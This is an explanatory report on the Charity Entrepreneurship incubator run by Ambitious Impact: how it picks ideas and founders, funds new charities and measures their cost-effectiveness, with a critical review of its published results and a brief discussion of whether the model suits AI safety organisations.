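# The Charity Entrepreneurship incubation model and its use as a template for AI safety organisations

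## What Charity Entrepreneurship is and how charities are judged

Charity Entrepreneurship is a training programme for people who want to start charities, run since 2019 by the London nonprofit Ambitious Impact (AIM). AIM's researchers look for interventions that would do a lot of good per dollar and that too few organisations carry out. AIM then recruits founders, trains them for about two months, pairs them with each other and with an idea, and introduces them to donors who may give a seed grant, a new charity's first funding. By AIM's count, the programme has launched more than 50 nonprofits since 2018, which together reach 75 million people and a billion animals (Coefficient Giving, *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits*, 2026).

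Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has a stake in AIM because it directs the money of Good Ventures, AIM's biggest donor in the year to March 2025. In its accounts for that year, filed under its registered name, Charity Entrepreneurship, AIM reported £1.95 million from Good Ventures out of a total income of £4.33 million.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with their money and time. AIM came out of that movement and still draws funders and recruits from it. By July 2022, it had received nearly $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1 million from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Ambitious Impact* page.

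### What an incubator does

An incubator helps to create organisations, while an accelerator helps existing ones grow faster, though people use the words loosely. In its launch post, Charity Entrepreneurship (now AIM) compared its plans to Y Combinator, which invests in young companies and coaches them. But Y Combinator's founders mostly arrive with a company or an idea for one, whereas AIM supplies the idea and often the co-founder. Coefficient Giving identifies this as the difference between AIM and most other incubators.

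There are exceptions. Ambitious Impact (AIM) has considered some applicants who brought their own ideas, and it has announced that founders in the round starting in February 2027 will get a broad problem in animal welfare and have to find the solution themselves.

A grantmaker funds organisations and usually leaves their design to the applicants. AIM does a little grantmaking, but the seed grants come from the Seed Network, a group of about thirty individual donors. Near the end of the programme, each team writes a proposal, which goes to the network after AIM's staff have commented on it. AIM also runs "funding circles", in which donors with a shared interest look for charities together. These circles directed $5.8 million in the year to March 2025. AIM's trustees have considered a separate grantmaking arm, partly so that the staff who coach founders would not also decide on their funding.

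A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that lends its legal status to a project that has none. It holds the project's funds and can receive tax-deductible donations on its behalf, so a new team can start work before registering anywhere. AIM relies on two American sponsors, Players Philanthropy Fund and Anti Entropy.

### History

Joey Savoie, AIM's co-founder and first chief executive, used this method to start a charity before he offered it to anyone else. In 2016 a team of four spent six months researching which charity would be most worth founding. This led Joey and Katherine Savoie to set up Charity Science Health, which sent Indian parents text-message reminders about their children's vaccinations. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity Science Health* page, it reached 250,000 caregivers across seven states before it merged in April 2020 with Suvita, a younger charity from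 AIM's programme.

The second charity took far less work. The team gave Brendan Eappen a $30,000 seed grant, an hour of mentoring a week and some introductions. He found a co-founder and launched Fortify Health, which adds iron to flour to reduce anaemia. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, this success with so little support persuaded Savoie to turn the incubation work into a full organisation. His co-founder was Karolina Sarek, a researcher who had worked on measurement and evaluation. She had already co-founded an organisation to improve the impact of nonprofits, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Karolina Sarek* profile.

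The launch post supported the idea with a rough calculation. A founder needs three to eight years to get a charity running without them, and an incubator might launch two or three charities in each of those years. To match that, a founder who started one more charity instead would have to be 6 to 24 times better at it than the people the incubator trains. The calculation assumes that most trainees would not have founded anything otherwise, which the post argued for but could not yet show. The post also set a target of one to three charities a year good enough to win GiveWell's early-stage grants or a recommendation from Animal Charity Evaluators. AIM thus chose to measure its success by the judgments of outside evaluators before it had run its first cohort.

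AIM dates its start to 2018. It ran its first programme in the summer of 2019, which produced six charities. Its research topic for that first year was animals, and it was considering the "far future" for the next, a category in which effective altruists usually include risks from advanced AI. AIM was a project of Charity Science, a Canadian foundation, until it became a registered English charity in September 2021.

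By early 2024 the programme had founded 31 projects, and AIM had also begun to train grantmakers and researchers. That February the organisation renamed itself Ambitious Impact and kept the name Charity Entrepreneurship for the incubation programme. In *Ambitious Impact (AIM)* (2024), Savoie and Sarek explained that they expected new programmes for other careers to do more good than raising the incubation programme's output to 20 charities a year. But in the report for the year to March 2025, the trustees described a deliberate turn back towards the incubation programme, with a goal of about 20 new organisations a year. By the summer AIM had decided to close its research training and its programme for fundraising groups, and was putting 70% of its resources into the incubation programme, according to its job advert *Chief Executive Officer* (2025).

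AIM published that advert because both founders were leaving. Sarek had stepped down from management in July 2024. Savoie announced his departure in February 2025, explaining that AIM was stable, that he might do more good elsewhere, and that he was better suited to founding organisations than running them. The board considered over 100 candidates and chose Samantha Kagel, who had led the incubation programme for a year and a half and had earlier worked at Google. She became chief executive on 1 December 2025 (AIM, 2025).

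Savoie and Sarek now sit on the board of trustees. Charity Entrepreneurship's *About CE* page lists six trustees, and at least five are insiders: the two co-founders, a former senior manager, and two founders of charities that came through the programme. AIM argues that insiders understand the work well enough to hold managers to account. That may be so, but a sceptical check on AIM's results has to come from outside the board.

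### Cost-effectiveness

The figure of 75 million people reached counts a child who survived the same as a driver who drove through a safer junction. To compare charities, evaluators want to know how much each person gained and at what cost.

The usual unit for health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as about 30 DALYs, and living for five years with an illness that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as one. Evaluators divide a charity's spending by the number of DALYs it averts to get its cost per DALY averted.

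A hypothetical charity that spends $200,000 to treat 8,000 people for a lung disease, giving each of them half a year of healthy life, averts 4,000 DALYs at $50 each. If 2,000 of those patients would have found treatment anyway, the charity is responsible for averting only 3,000 DALYs, at about $67 each. A charity's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. AIM also tries to adjust the costs, by asking what a charity's money and staff could have done elsewhere.

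The multiple of cash instead measures how much more good the charity does than it would by giving the money to poor households. To calculate it, an analyst has to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a year of health. Suppose the analyst decides that $500 given to a very poor family does as much good as averting one DALY. Then $200,000 in cash is worth 400 DALYs, and the charity's 4,000 DALYs make it "10x cash". A colleague who values income twice as highly, at $250 per DALY, will rate the same charity at 5x for the same health gains. Two multiples are comparable only if they use the same exchange rate between income and health, and that rate is in large part a moral judgement.

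Some analysts prefer the WELLBY, which is one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year. A programme that raises 1,000 people from five to six for two years produces 2,000 WELLBYs. If it costs $200,000, that is $100 per WELLBY. The unit can capture grief or loneliness, which health measures mostly miss. However, it relies on self-reports and counts a step from two to three as equal to a step from seven to eight. Neither unit fits animals, for which AIM uses "suffering-adjusted days".

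AIM launched nine charities from the two cohorts it reports for the year to March 2025, and it estimates their cost-effectiveness in different units. It put ACTRA, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce crime in Latin America, at 13 to 29 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and the Radius Institute, a road safety group, at $8 per DALY. It put the Oxygen Access Project, which improves the supply of medical oxygen to hospitals, at $2,500 per life saved, and Scale Welfare, a fish charity, at 44.6 suffering-adjusted days per dollar. These figures are forecasts, and the second cohort was still in training when the financial year closed. The estimates appear in an audited document, but the auditors gave no assurance on anything outside the financial statements.

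### The evaluators

Three outside bodies matter most for the charities that AIM launches.

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that searches for programmes, mainly in health, that save or improve lives cheaply. It usually expresses its estimates as multiples of the benefit of giving people cash. It publishes a very short list of top charities for donors who want a well-tested choice. It also recommends grants case by case, and a grant can be a much weaker endorsement than a place on the list. GiveWell's early-stage programme gave Charity Science Health $200,000 in 2016 and then covered the full costs of its second year, although GiveWell (2017) saw only limited evidence that text-message reminders work in developing countries. In April 2023, GiveWell recommended a grant that would roughly triple Suvita's budget, despite some uncertainty about whether Suvita could absorb it (GiveWell, *Suvita*,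 2023).

The grant to Notify Health, a vaccination-reminder charity in Nigeria, was even more tentative. GiveWell's *Notify Health* (2025) page describes $160,000 of bridge funding to cover most of the charity's budget for two quarters. GiveWell did not plan to consider another grant until the charity had a more settled programme, which it expected to take one or two years. AIM reports that nine of its charities have received GiveWell funding (ten, in the 2025 job advert). This is therefore good evidence that careful outsiders found the ideas worth paying to test, but weaker evidence that the programmes work.

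Founders Pledge, based in London, mostly serves entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of what they earn when they sell their companies. Its researchers recommend charities to these members and make grants from pooled funds. It tends to be more willing than GiveWell to back policy work and other work with large potential benefits but weaker evidence, so its recommendations are judgements that the expected return is high. Founders Pledge also gave AIM itself £286,724 in the year to March 2025, so it has some connection to the charities it assesses.

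Animal Charity Evaluators does for animal charities roughly what GiveWell does for health charities. It assesses how much good applicants do, whether they could put more money to use and whether they are well run, then publishes a list of recommended charities. According to AIM's 2025 advert, two of the charities it incubated have been on that list. Animal suffering is much harder to measure reliably than deaths or infections, so a place on the list is best read as a comparison with other animal charities, not with health charities.

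### The question for AI safety

Several newer incubators have adopted this format for organisations concerned with advanced AI. Their charities would work on either technical AI safety or AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not. AI governance is work on the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI.

It is hard to see how to do the $200,000 calculation for either. A group that builds a better test for dangerous behaviour in AI models has a budget, as the lung charity does, but nobody can count its benefit at the end of the year, because that depends on whether a developer adopts the test, whether the test catches something other checks would have missed, and how bad the consequences of missing it would have been.

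For this model to produce good AI safety organisations, researchers would have to be able to pick promising ideas before the founders arrive, as AIM's researchers do for health, and founders who are mostly generalists would have to be able to carry them out. Someone outside these organisations would also have to be able to tell the good ones from the middling ones, and AI safety has no evaluator with GiveWell's standing.

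## How the programme turns a research report into a new charity

AIM chooses charity ideas before it looks for founders. Its researchers work through several hundred possible charities a year and recommend about a dozen, from which the founders pick. Charity Entrepreneurship roughly estimates that in the year to March 2025 its staff spent about 20% of their time on research, 23% on recruitment and 45% on running the programmes.

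### Cutting the list

AIM researches one field at a time and recommends roughly one in fifty of the ideas it starts with. A round on farmed animals that ended around July 2024 went from about 130 ideas to three. A health and development round that ended at about the same time went from about 240 ideas to four, as did a round on income and growth that ran from August 2024 to January 2025.

In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2021-2022*, AIM set out the stages of a round and the staff hours it allowed for each.

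| Stage | Staff hours | What the researchers do | Ideas left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process design | about 150 | Set a benchmark, write templates, do a test run | |
| Topic learning | about 100 | Read widely in the field | |
| Generating ideas | about 50 | Ask experts and organisations, drop the obviously weak ideas | 200–350 |
| Quick prioritisation | about 190 | Two people rate each idea separately, then meet to decide | about 60 |
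| Sorting | about 130 | Spend half an hour per idea on each of three questions | about 15 |
| Shallow investigation | about 150 | Write a 5–10 hour report on each idea and interview experts | 5–10 |
| Deep dive | 700–900 | Write a full report on each idea | 2–4 |
| Implementation reports | 5–30 | Advise founders on how to start | 2–3 |

These stages take 1,475 to 1,700 hours in total, about half of them in the deep dive. If the process produces three ideas, AIM has spent roughly 500 hours or more on each.

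In the early quick prioritisation stage, each rater spends only 2 to 12 minutes on an idea, so the researchers will sometimes reject a good one. AIM can accept this because it needs only a few good ideas from each round. Letting a bad idea through is a worse mistake, since two founders may spend years on it.

When sorting ideas, researchers consider the strength of the evidence, how hard the charity would be to run, and a rough model of how much good it would do per dollar. Evidence can include randomised controlled trials (which compare people randomly chosen to receive a programme with people who were not), country-level data, agreement among experts, or the record of an organisation already doing the work. In the shallow investigation, researchers look for evidence against the idea.

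For the deep dive, the researchers write out each step needed for the charity's work to produce the benefit (a "theory of change") and rate the evidence for each one. They choose a country by scoring candidates on several weighted factors. They also build a full cost-effectiveness model, check who else does this work and whether a new charity could grow, and send the report to experts before a final decision meeting.

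AIM has kept changing this process. In 2020 it began with over 1,000 ideas in four fields and cut them to about a hundred, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report*. Four staff, helped by several research fellows, spent six months on the health round of 2022–23, which started with over 300 ideas. Current rounds probably take fewer hours than the table shows, because AIM reduced its research team to three full-time people in the year to March 2025 and changed its methods to work faster. Trainees on its research programme contributed to most of the income and growth recommendations that year. AIM has since closed that programme. *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)* (Fairless, Murar and Cox, 2026) invited the public to send in ideas and outside experts to help.

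### What an idea has to clear

AIM listed five criteria in order of priority:

- The idea must be substantially better than a benchmark. For health policy, the benchmark was five times the cost-effectiveness of the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bed nets, and GiveWell's other top charities.
- There should be few ways for a new charity to fail at it.
- The recommended ideas should differ from each other.
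- The evidence should be strong and hold up under uncertainty.
- The expected good should be as large as possible.

In a later version of the list, Charity Entrepreneurship numbered evidence quality second.

The high benchmark makes sense because the researchers start with hundreds of uncertain estimates and keep the few ideas that look best. Some of those ideas look good only because their estimates were too high, so the selected ideas will on average turn out worse than forecast. An idea that has to look five times better than a bed net charity can lose most of its estimated advantage and still be worth starting.

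An idea that does notably better on some of AIM's criteria can pass despite weaknesses on others. For example, *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* presents six ideas from research in the first half of 2025, including a charity to train the owners and workers of brick kilns in South Asia to burn less coal. AIM estimated that it would cost $150 to $300 per DALY, many times the figure for the health charities it launched the year before. But it also estimated a cost of $1.60 to $4.70 per ton of carbon dioxide, well below that round's benchmark of $33.

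The evidence behind the six ideas also varies. The brick kiln idea depends mainly on one large randomised trial, which found that the training cut emissions by 20% (plausible range 5.6% to 34.2%). A plan to persuade supermarkets to sell more plant protein relies largely on case studies, and AIM called that evidence "relatively weak, but promising". A recommendation therefore means that AIM thinks the idea is a good bet for a small grant, even if the programme is unproven.

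Ideas can also reach founders without going through a research round. AIM takes suggestions from trusted collaborators, and GiveWell proposed one of the six, a hygiene programme for the households of patients hospitalised with diarrhoea. AIM also revisits its old recommendations, and in 2024 it reissued kangaroo care, in which mothers hold underweight newborns against their skin. Applicants can also propose their own ideas, although AIM closed this route for the September 2026 cohort, according to the EA Forum.

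### One idea from list to launch

For example, AIM's research on farm loans led to a new charity. Many small dairy farmers in Kenya could sell more milk if their cows had more water, and a storage tank would provide it. They cannot pay for a tank all at once, and lenders ask for collateral that they do not have. With an asset-collateralised loan, the tank is the collateral, which lowers the risk to the lender. AIM's idea was a charity that would persuade savings cooperatives to offer these loans and help them do it, without lending any money itself.

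The idea was one of about 240 that AIM considered from August 2024 in the income and growth round. It did not make the final four in January 2025, but AIM reconsidered and recommended it later that year.

The recommendation relied mainly on one study of 1,804 Kenyan farmers, which found that the loans increased milk sales, income and consumption. AIM acknowledged that the study was more than ten years old and that its results were statistically significant only after trimming the data, which usually means removing the most extreme values. AIM considered the trimming justified and reported that newer evidence, some of it unpublished, supported the findings.

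In its model, AIM assumed that a loan would raise milk sales by 9%, a discounted figure, adding about 400 Kenyan shillings a month to a household's income. That gave 82 "consumption doublings" per $1,000, or about $12 each. A consumption doubling is the benefit of doubling what someone can spend, usually for a year. AIM also looked for competitors and found none outside Kenya and one inside it, PxD, which was working with five cooperatives as a sideline.

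AIM advertised the idea for the cohort starting in February 2026, but two participants in the previous cohort, Kristina Mahony and William Lawless, took it up first. *Announcing four new charities!* (Ambitious Impact, 2025) introduced their charity, the Better Season Project, about 16 months after the research round began. The founders chose Kenya's Rift Valley and plan to help up to eight cooperatives make their first loans.

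They say their biggest uncertainty is how much help a cooperative needs before it can offer these loans at a profit. The study of farmers does not settle this because it covers how loans affect farmers, and the charity's job is to change what lenders do. The founders will have to find out for themselves how hard that is.

The founders also left out some of the research's caution when they launched the charity. They cite evidence that the loans raised monthly milk sales by 15% to 67%, while AIM's own model used 9%. They do not mention the age of the study or the trimmed data. They adopted AIM's forecast of $12 per income doubling as their goal. They equate this with about $30 per DALY, which treats a DALY as worth two and a half doublings of income.

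### Selecting the founders

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Apply* lists five application stages. The first is a form that takes about 30 minutes and includes a CV, multiple-choice questions and two short written answers. Applicants then do a three-hour test task in which they compare their own career options, followed by a 30-minute recorded interview about how they would act in particular situations. A second three-hour task tests traits that AIM considers crucial for founders, and the last stage is a one-hour interview by video call. AIM invites only promising candidates to each new stage, so most people spend far less than the full eight hours.

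AIM asks for no particular degree or work experience. It looks for people who can lead, change their minds when the evidence changes, have a record of doing something very well, and are willing to work on different ideas in different countries. It hides applicants' identities from assessors where it can, to reduce bias.

Admission has become much more competitive. In 2019, Charity Entrepreneurship had 145 applicants, accepted 17 and trained 13. It now reports thousands of applications and picks the top 10 to 20 people for each programme. According to *Why doesn’t AIM maintain a ‘near-miss’ founder pool between CEIP rounds?*, a member of AIM's team once put the number of applications at over 4,000. If that was for a single round, AIM accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. In 2019, staff spent about an hour and a half on each applicant. At that rate, 4,000 applicants would occupy more than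 three full-time staff for a year, which helps to explain why AIM has been automating part of the process.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this process picks founders. In 2019, interview scores and test task scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.2. AIM attributed this to interviews and tasks measuring different abilities, as it had intended, but one of them may also measure very little. Only the founders' later results can settle that, and Joey Savoie has claimed that AIM's vetting predicts those results fairly accurately.

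AIM probably turns down many people who would have done well, because it has so many applicants for so few places. *How I got accepted into AIM's Charity Entrepreneurship* describes a founder who got in while still an undergraduate, having applied after the deadline with no experience in global health. From what this founder could tell, AIM errs towards rejecting good candidates rather than accepting poor ones, though someone who got in is badly placed to judge that. Charity Entrepreneurship says that everyone left late in the process is talented. Flexibility then counts for a lot, partly because a person who is open to several ideas has more possible co-founders.

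AIM could save effort by reconsidering people it narrowly rejected. Savoie has estimated that recruiting only from earlier applicants would save about 90% of the time spent on vetting and communications but lose about half of the talent pool. He would probably think this wasn't worth it, since he believes that the best fifth of founders produce most of the impact.

### Training and pairing

The two-month programme runs mostly online, with two weeks in London. Participants work full time and AIM pays them a stipend. In 2026 AIM scheduled three cohorts for the first time. The February to April cohort covered animals, health and climate. For June and July, AIM planned a special round for organisations that would make philanthropy more effective, with 6 to 10 participants instead of the usual 10 to 15 (Charity Entrepreneurship's *Impactful Philanthropy*). The cohort starting on 14 September covered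 health.

Participants learn mostly by working in pairs. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* describes 42 partner projects, along with video lectures and discussion groups. Participants practise reviewing evidence, modelling cost-effectiveness, planning a pilot, budgeting, hiring and pitching to donors. They reuse much of this work, because each team needs an evidence review, a first-year plan and a budget by the end.

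The projects also let participants try each other out as co-founders. If AIM rotated partners evenly through 42 projects in a cohort of twelve, each person would work with each of the others three or four times before choosing. They would learn far more about each other than people usually do in a few meetings, though less than they would from running something together for a year. AIM's mentors help each participant choose, and AIM reports that alumni most often name co-founder matching as the most valuable part of the programme.

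Participants have to choose an idea and a co-founder at the same time. AIM typically offers five or six ideas, each with a report that took at least 80 hours to produce. The February 2026 cohort had eight, because two animal ideas were left over from the 2024 round. One was to campaign against caged hens in the Middle East, and the other was to prevent broken breastbones in laying hens. No one had taken up either in the year or so since AIM first recommended them, while all four health ideas from 2024 had become charities. AIM's research determines which ideas are offered, but which ones become charities depends on the tastes and skills of a dozen people. Recent cohorts have produced four or five teams, so some participants leave without a charity.

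After the launch, the founders make the choices. Savoie argues that the effects of these choices multiply rather than add up, so a charity with a good idea and good founders may still do little if it picks the wrong country. His example is Fortify Health, the flour charity that AIM's founders helped to start. Early on, it could have switched to a programme with government support and more secure funding, but that programme would have done less good per dollar. The charity declined, and Savoie credits this decision for GiveWell's later support. This is a single case, told by someone who helped to start the charity, but it explains why he prefers giving a lot of help to a few charities over giving a little to many.

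### The seed grant

At the end of the programme, each team asks the donors of the Seed Network to fund its first year. Twice a year, according to Ambitious Impact's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, these donors receive the research reports and proposals for four to eight charities, attend a short meeting and decide which, if any, to support. Most give between $10,000 and $200,000 a year. AIM says that founders learn the outcome within a week of finishing the programme, and that over 80% of proposals since 2019 have received funding.

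That success rate is good for founders, but donors may not be checking AIM's judgement very closely. Most members spend 2 to 10 hours on a round of four to eight charities, which is between 15 minutes and two and a half hours on each. That is enough time to read a summary and form a view of the founders, but too little to rebuild a cost-effectiveness model, so donors are mostly trusting AIM's research and selection. AIM tells them that about a fifth of seed-stage charities close within two years.

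Recent cohorts have raised similar totals. The four charities from the August to October 2024 cohort raised $647,000, or about $160,000 each. The five from the February to April 2025 cohort raised just over $650,000, or about $130,000 each. The four that AIM announced in December 2025, including the Better Season Project, raised $696,000, or $174,000 each. For the 2026 programme, AIM advertised grants averaging £120,000, with a maximum of $200,000 (*Incubation Program, Charity Entrepreneurship*).

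A new charity often has no legal status when its grant arrives. Players Philanthropy Fund, one of AIM's two fiscal sponsors, then opens a separate bank account for it. Anti Entropy, the other sponsor, gives more hands-on help. For accounting purposes, AIM generally treats a charity as independent once it has a bank account in its own name and controls its own spending. AIM's operations staff keep helping charities that have not yet registered.

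### Why money runs short after the first year

By autumn 2025, AIM had paid out $3.6 million in seed grants, and its charities had raised over $68 million in total (Charity Entrepreneurship). The seed grant is therefore a small part of the money a successful charity needs, and the funding that follows is much harder to raise.

Savoie says a typical charity might need $150,000 in its first year, $250,000 in its second and $400,000 in its third, and about $2 million in total over years two to five. He thinks the same donors provide seed and mid-stage money, and that they can easily cover the small early grants but not the larger later ones. Bigger funders are not ready to take over. GiveWell, for example, does not name an organisation as a top charity if it can use only $1 million a year, and governments rarely consider projects so young.

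He cites D-Prize, which gives new organisations seed grants of $20,000 and has consistently found that their biggest difficulties come in the middle years, especially if they have few contacts in cities such as London and San Francisco. He also cites AIM, which foresaw the same problem in mental health. It had promising ideas, willing founders and probably enough seed money, but no confidence that anyone would fund the second year, so it helped set up a group of mental health donors before the charities needed their money.

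That group became one of AIM's four funding circles. Each circle ran twice in the year to March 2025. Together they gave $5.8 million, including $1.8 million from the mental health circle and $650,000 from a new circle for animal welfare. Some of the money went to charities that AIM did not incubate.

In March 2025 AIM added a partnership with the AMP Fund, which provides $500,000 a year for three years to AIM's charities aged 12 to 36 months. AIM says useful mid-stage grants are $50,000 to $300,000 each, so the partnership can fund two to ten a year. It does not cover charities in their fourth and fifth years, when their budgets are largest.

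After these changes, the trustees concluded that AIM could responsibly launch more charities and that the main constraint was now the supply of excellent founders. This is why their goal is about 20 launches a year. Savoie's own figures make that look optimistic. If AIM launched 20 charities every year and each needed $2 million over the following four years, together they would eventually need about $40 million a year. If a fifth closed before raising any of that, the rest would still need $32 million a year, nearly half of everything AIM's charities had raised since 2018. Some of the money will come from GiveWell, which gave $7.5 million in new funding to five of the charities between April 2024 and April 2025. The circles and the AMP money cover only a fraction of what remains.

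The trustees answer that results are very uneven. They want at least one exceptional charity from each cohort and admit that they do not yet fully understand what produces one. They reason that more launches give more chances, and that a merely decent charity can close without much loss. Savoie had argued against this approach before AIM adopted the new goal. He wrote that Y Combinator can earn more in total by accepting more companies, even if the average company is worth less, but that charities compete for limited donations and donors do not reliably pick the best ones. On that view, each mediocre charity that survives may take money from a better one.

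Founders need to think about further funding almost as soon as they launch. When Mahony and Lawless launched the Better Season Project with its seed grant, they asked readers for advice on how to fund it in the medium and long term.

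## Results for the whole set of charities, including those that closed

AIM spends hundreds of hours choosing each idea and turns down almost everyone who applies to found a charity. If this selection works, the charities should do well as a group. By March 2023, AIM had launched 23 charities in four years. That month it estimated, in Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch. How are CE charities progressing?* (2023), that 40% of them were level with or ahead of the most cost-effective charities in their fields, another 40% were in a "steady state", and the remaining 20% had closed or might close.

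### How AIM sorted the charities

AIM's top group is for charities that are as cost-effective as the strongest in their field, such as those that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommend. The middle group, called steady-state, is for charities that do some good but have not reached that level, or whose cost-effectiveness is unclear. The bottom group combines charities that had already closed with those that AIM thought might close. AIM put every new charity in the middle group for its first year.

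AIM sorted the charities itself, and the post does not show which ones it put in each group. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Summary of our charities' impact*, a page from about the same time, describes AIM's method. AIM compares its own impact estimates with those of the charities, funders, and research groups such as GiveWell, Founders Pledge and Rethink Priorities. It looks for agreement, gives some sources more weight than others, and discounts some of their results because it thinks it is stricter than most about what would have happened anyway. It does not publish the weights or discounts, so an outsider cannot reproduce the sorting.

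On that page AIM also worded the claim more cautiously, writing that about 80% of its charities survive and that half of those are "on track to being global field leaders". This is the same 40%, but described as on track to lead their fields rather than already leading them. The weaker claim is easier to believe of charities that were mostly under four years old.

The first-year rule lowers the share of charities in both the top and bottom groups. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record*, five teams launched in 2022, and all of them were less than a year old in March 2023. If the percentages describe the 23 charities as they then stood, about nine were in the top group, nine in the middle and five at the bottom. The five newest would fill more than half of the middle group. Among the 18 older charities, about half would then have matched the best in their field, compared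 with AIM's figure of 40% for the whole set, and more than a quarter would have closed or been at risk, compared with 20%.

AIM also estimated that its average co-founder does as much good as someone who donates about $380,000 a year to GiveWell's top picks, and that the best third do four times as much. The two figures cannot both be right if "average" means the mean, because a third of the founders at $1.52 million each would bring the mean above $500,000 even if the others achieved nothing. AIM may have meant that a typical founder achieves $380,000. It warned readers to treat its estimates as "very rough best guesses".

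### Objections and Savoie's reply

Most readers who commented on the 2023 post admired AIM's work, but several doubted the numbers. One called the success rates "implausibly good" because the charities were young and mostly small, and it takes years to learn to run a good organisation. This reader expected most new charities to turn out not to be cost-effective even if AIM did its job perfectly, because charitable work is hard and some of it does harm. The reader therefore thought that some charities in the top group did not belong there and that many steady-state charities belonged at the bottom. The reader also thought that the three groups were too vague and left out some possible outcomes.

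The same reader pointed out that the post was also an advertisement, inviting people to apply to the programme by 12 March, only days later. This gave AIM a reason to present its charities in a good light, though that alone does not make the figures wrong. AIM's selection of charities was not entirely flattering, since it left out Fortify Health, which another commenter believed had raised the most money of any AIM charity. AIM said it had limited the number of charities it contacted and that some were cautious about being linked to effective altruism.

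One commenter raised a more basic objection, that the reasoning could be circular. AIM picks an idea because its model predicts a lot of good per dollar. If AIM then rates the charity with the same model, the charity will look excellent unless the founders do something badly wrong. The commenter argued that a fair test would have to use only data that came in after AIM chose the idea, and that such data would be hard to find.

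Joey Savoie agreed that this is a real concern for almost any organisation that works by helping other charities. He answered that outside evaluators should do the checking. GiveWell and Founders Pledge have no reason to favour AIM's charities, and they compare them with everything else they might fund. If they regularly ranked AIM's charities among the best, AIM would not be relying only on its own assessment. He accepted that AIM would still inherit any mistakes the evaluators made.

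The commenter replied by separating three ways for a charity to fail:

- The founders may run the programme badly.
- The reasoning that connects the programme to its benefits may be faulty.
- The published evidence may be misleading, for example because successful programmes are more likely to appear in it.

An outside evaluator should catch most of the faulty reasoning. But it is probably reading the same studies as AIM, so its agreement is much weaker evidence against the third problem.

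The commenter also doubted the 40% figure because it is far above the success rate of commercial start-ups. Savoie expected a difference because few charities compete to do the most good per dollar, which leaves more easy wins. He added that investors count a company as a success only if it grows very large, while AIM would count a charity that spends $1 million a year at twice the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's top charities. He guessed that perhaps one in 25 of AIM's charities had a significant chance of reaching the size that investors look for.

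By this reasoning, the 40% measures how much good a charity does with each dollar, not how many dollars it can use. AIM's newer goal of one exceptional charity per cohort is more demanding, because Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025* defines such a "unicorn" by its scale as well as its cost-effectiveness. At a rate of one in 25, cohorts of four or five charities would produce one unicorn every five or six cohorts.

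One reader asked whether AIM would eventually run out of good ideas. In 2023, AIM estimated that about one great new idea would appear in each field each year, and that it could start about ten charities a year across four fields for the foreseeable future. It now aims to launch about 20 a year. Research in new fields such as climate and household income gives it more ideas to choose from, but unless the 2023 estimate was too pessimistic, it will also have to accept ideas it would once have ranked lower.

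AIM conceded the most on its "people reached" figures. A commenter wrote that with $10,000 he could reach a million people in Uganda with any message, whether or not it helped them. AIM agreed that readers pay too much attention to such numbers. It had used them because the charities were too young for proper measurement, and it said that many would need a randomised trial to establish their impact.

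The number of people reached can mean little, as the 2023 total shows. AIM reported that its charities had "meaningfully reached" over 15 million people and listed 15 million radio listeners in Nigeria among its examples. Almost the whole total therefore came from one charity, Family Empowerment Media, which broadcasts information about contraception. Later in the same post, AIM put that charity's audience so far at 5 million and wrote that it had built the capacity to reach 10 million more, so the total seems to have included people who had not yet heard a broadcast.

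### Bringing the totals up to date

AIM has since published several sets of totals, including those in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Charities* list, which has figures from July 2024, and in a recruiting post from the autumn of 2025.

| Date of figures | Charities launched | Money the charities raised | Seed grants | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 23 | $22.5 million | $1.88 million | 15 million |
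| 2023, undated | 27 | $25 million | not given | not given |
| July 2024 | over 40 | not given | $3.9 million | 35 million |
| Year to March 2025 | 9 in the year | not given | over $1 million in the year | 47 million |
| Autumn 2025 | over 50 | $68 million | $3.6 million | 75 million |

*Our Track Record* gives a much lower figure for money raised, over $30 million, although it lists charities that launched in 2025. AIM probably added the new charities to an old page without updating the total. The page describes Rutger Bregman's 2024 book as upcoming, and its news from New Zealand is about the run-up to the 2023 election. A total of $30 million would fit late 2023, because AIM had reported $22.5 million that January and $25 million later. The current figure is $68 million.

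The same thing seems to have happened to the number of people reached. Charity Entrepreneurship's autumn 2025 post has more than 75 million near the top and over 35 million near the end. The second figure matches the July 2024 list.

The seed grant total is harder to explain, because it fell from $3.9 million in 2024 to $3.6 million in 2025, and a running total should not fall. The two cohorts that finished between October 2024 and April 2025 together raised about $1.3 million, which should have taken the total past $5 million. AIM described the 2024 figure as money "secured" and the 2025 figure as money "disbursed". Some donors may have paid charities directly, in which case the second figure would leave their money out. The number of animals whose lives the charities could improve also fell, from up to 2.5 billion a year in 2023 to over 2 billion in 2024 and over 1 billion in 2025.

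The 2025 post also almost certainly contains a mistake. AIM wrote that many of its charities are estimated to be 20 to 60 times more cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities, but in 2023 it had compared figures of this size with GiveDirectly, which gives out cash. GiveWell's top charities do several times as much good per dollar as cash, so the 2025 comparison makes AIM's charities look several times more cost-effective than the underlying estimates do.

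The 2023 version was generous even when the comparison was with cash. AIM wrote that outside bodies had rated "many" of its charities at 20 to 30 times the benefit of cash. Of its four examples, only Family Empowerment Media had an outside rating that high, at 26 times from Founders Pledge and up to 60 from Rethink Priorities. Fortify Health was rated at 11 times. AIM itself calculated the multiple for the Lead Exposure Elimination Project by combining the team's estimate with a GiveWell figure, and warned that the comparison was not like for like. For the Shrimp Welfare Project, it cited an internal estimate.

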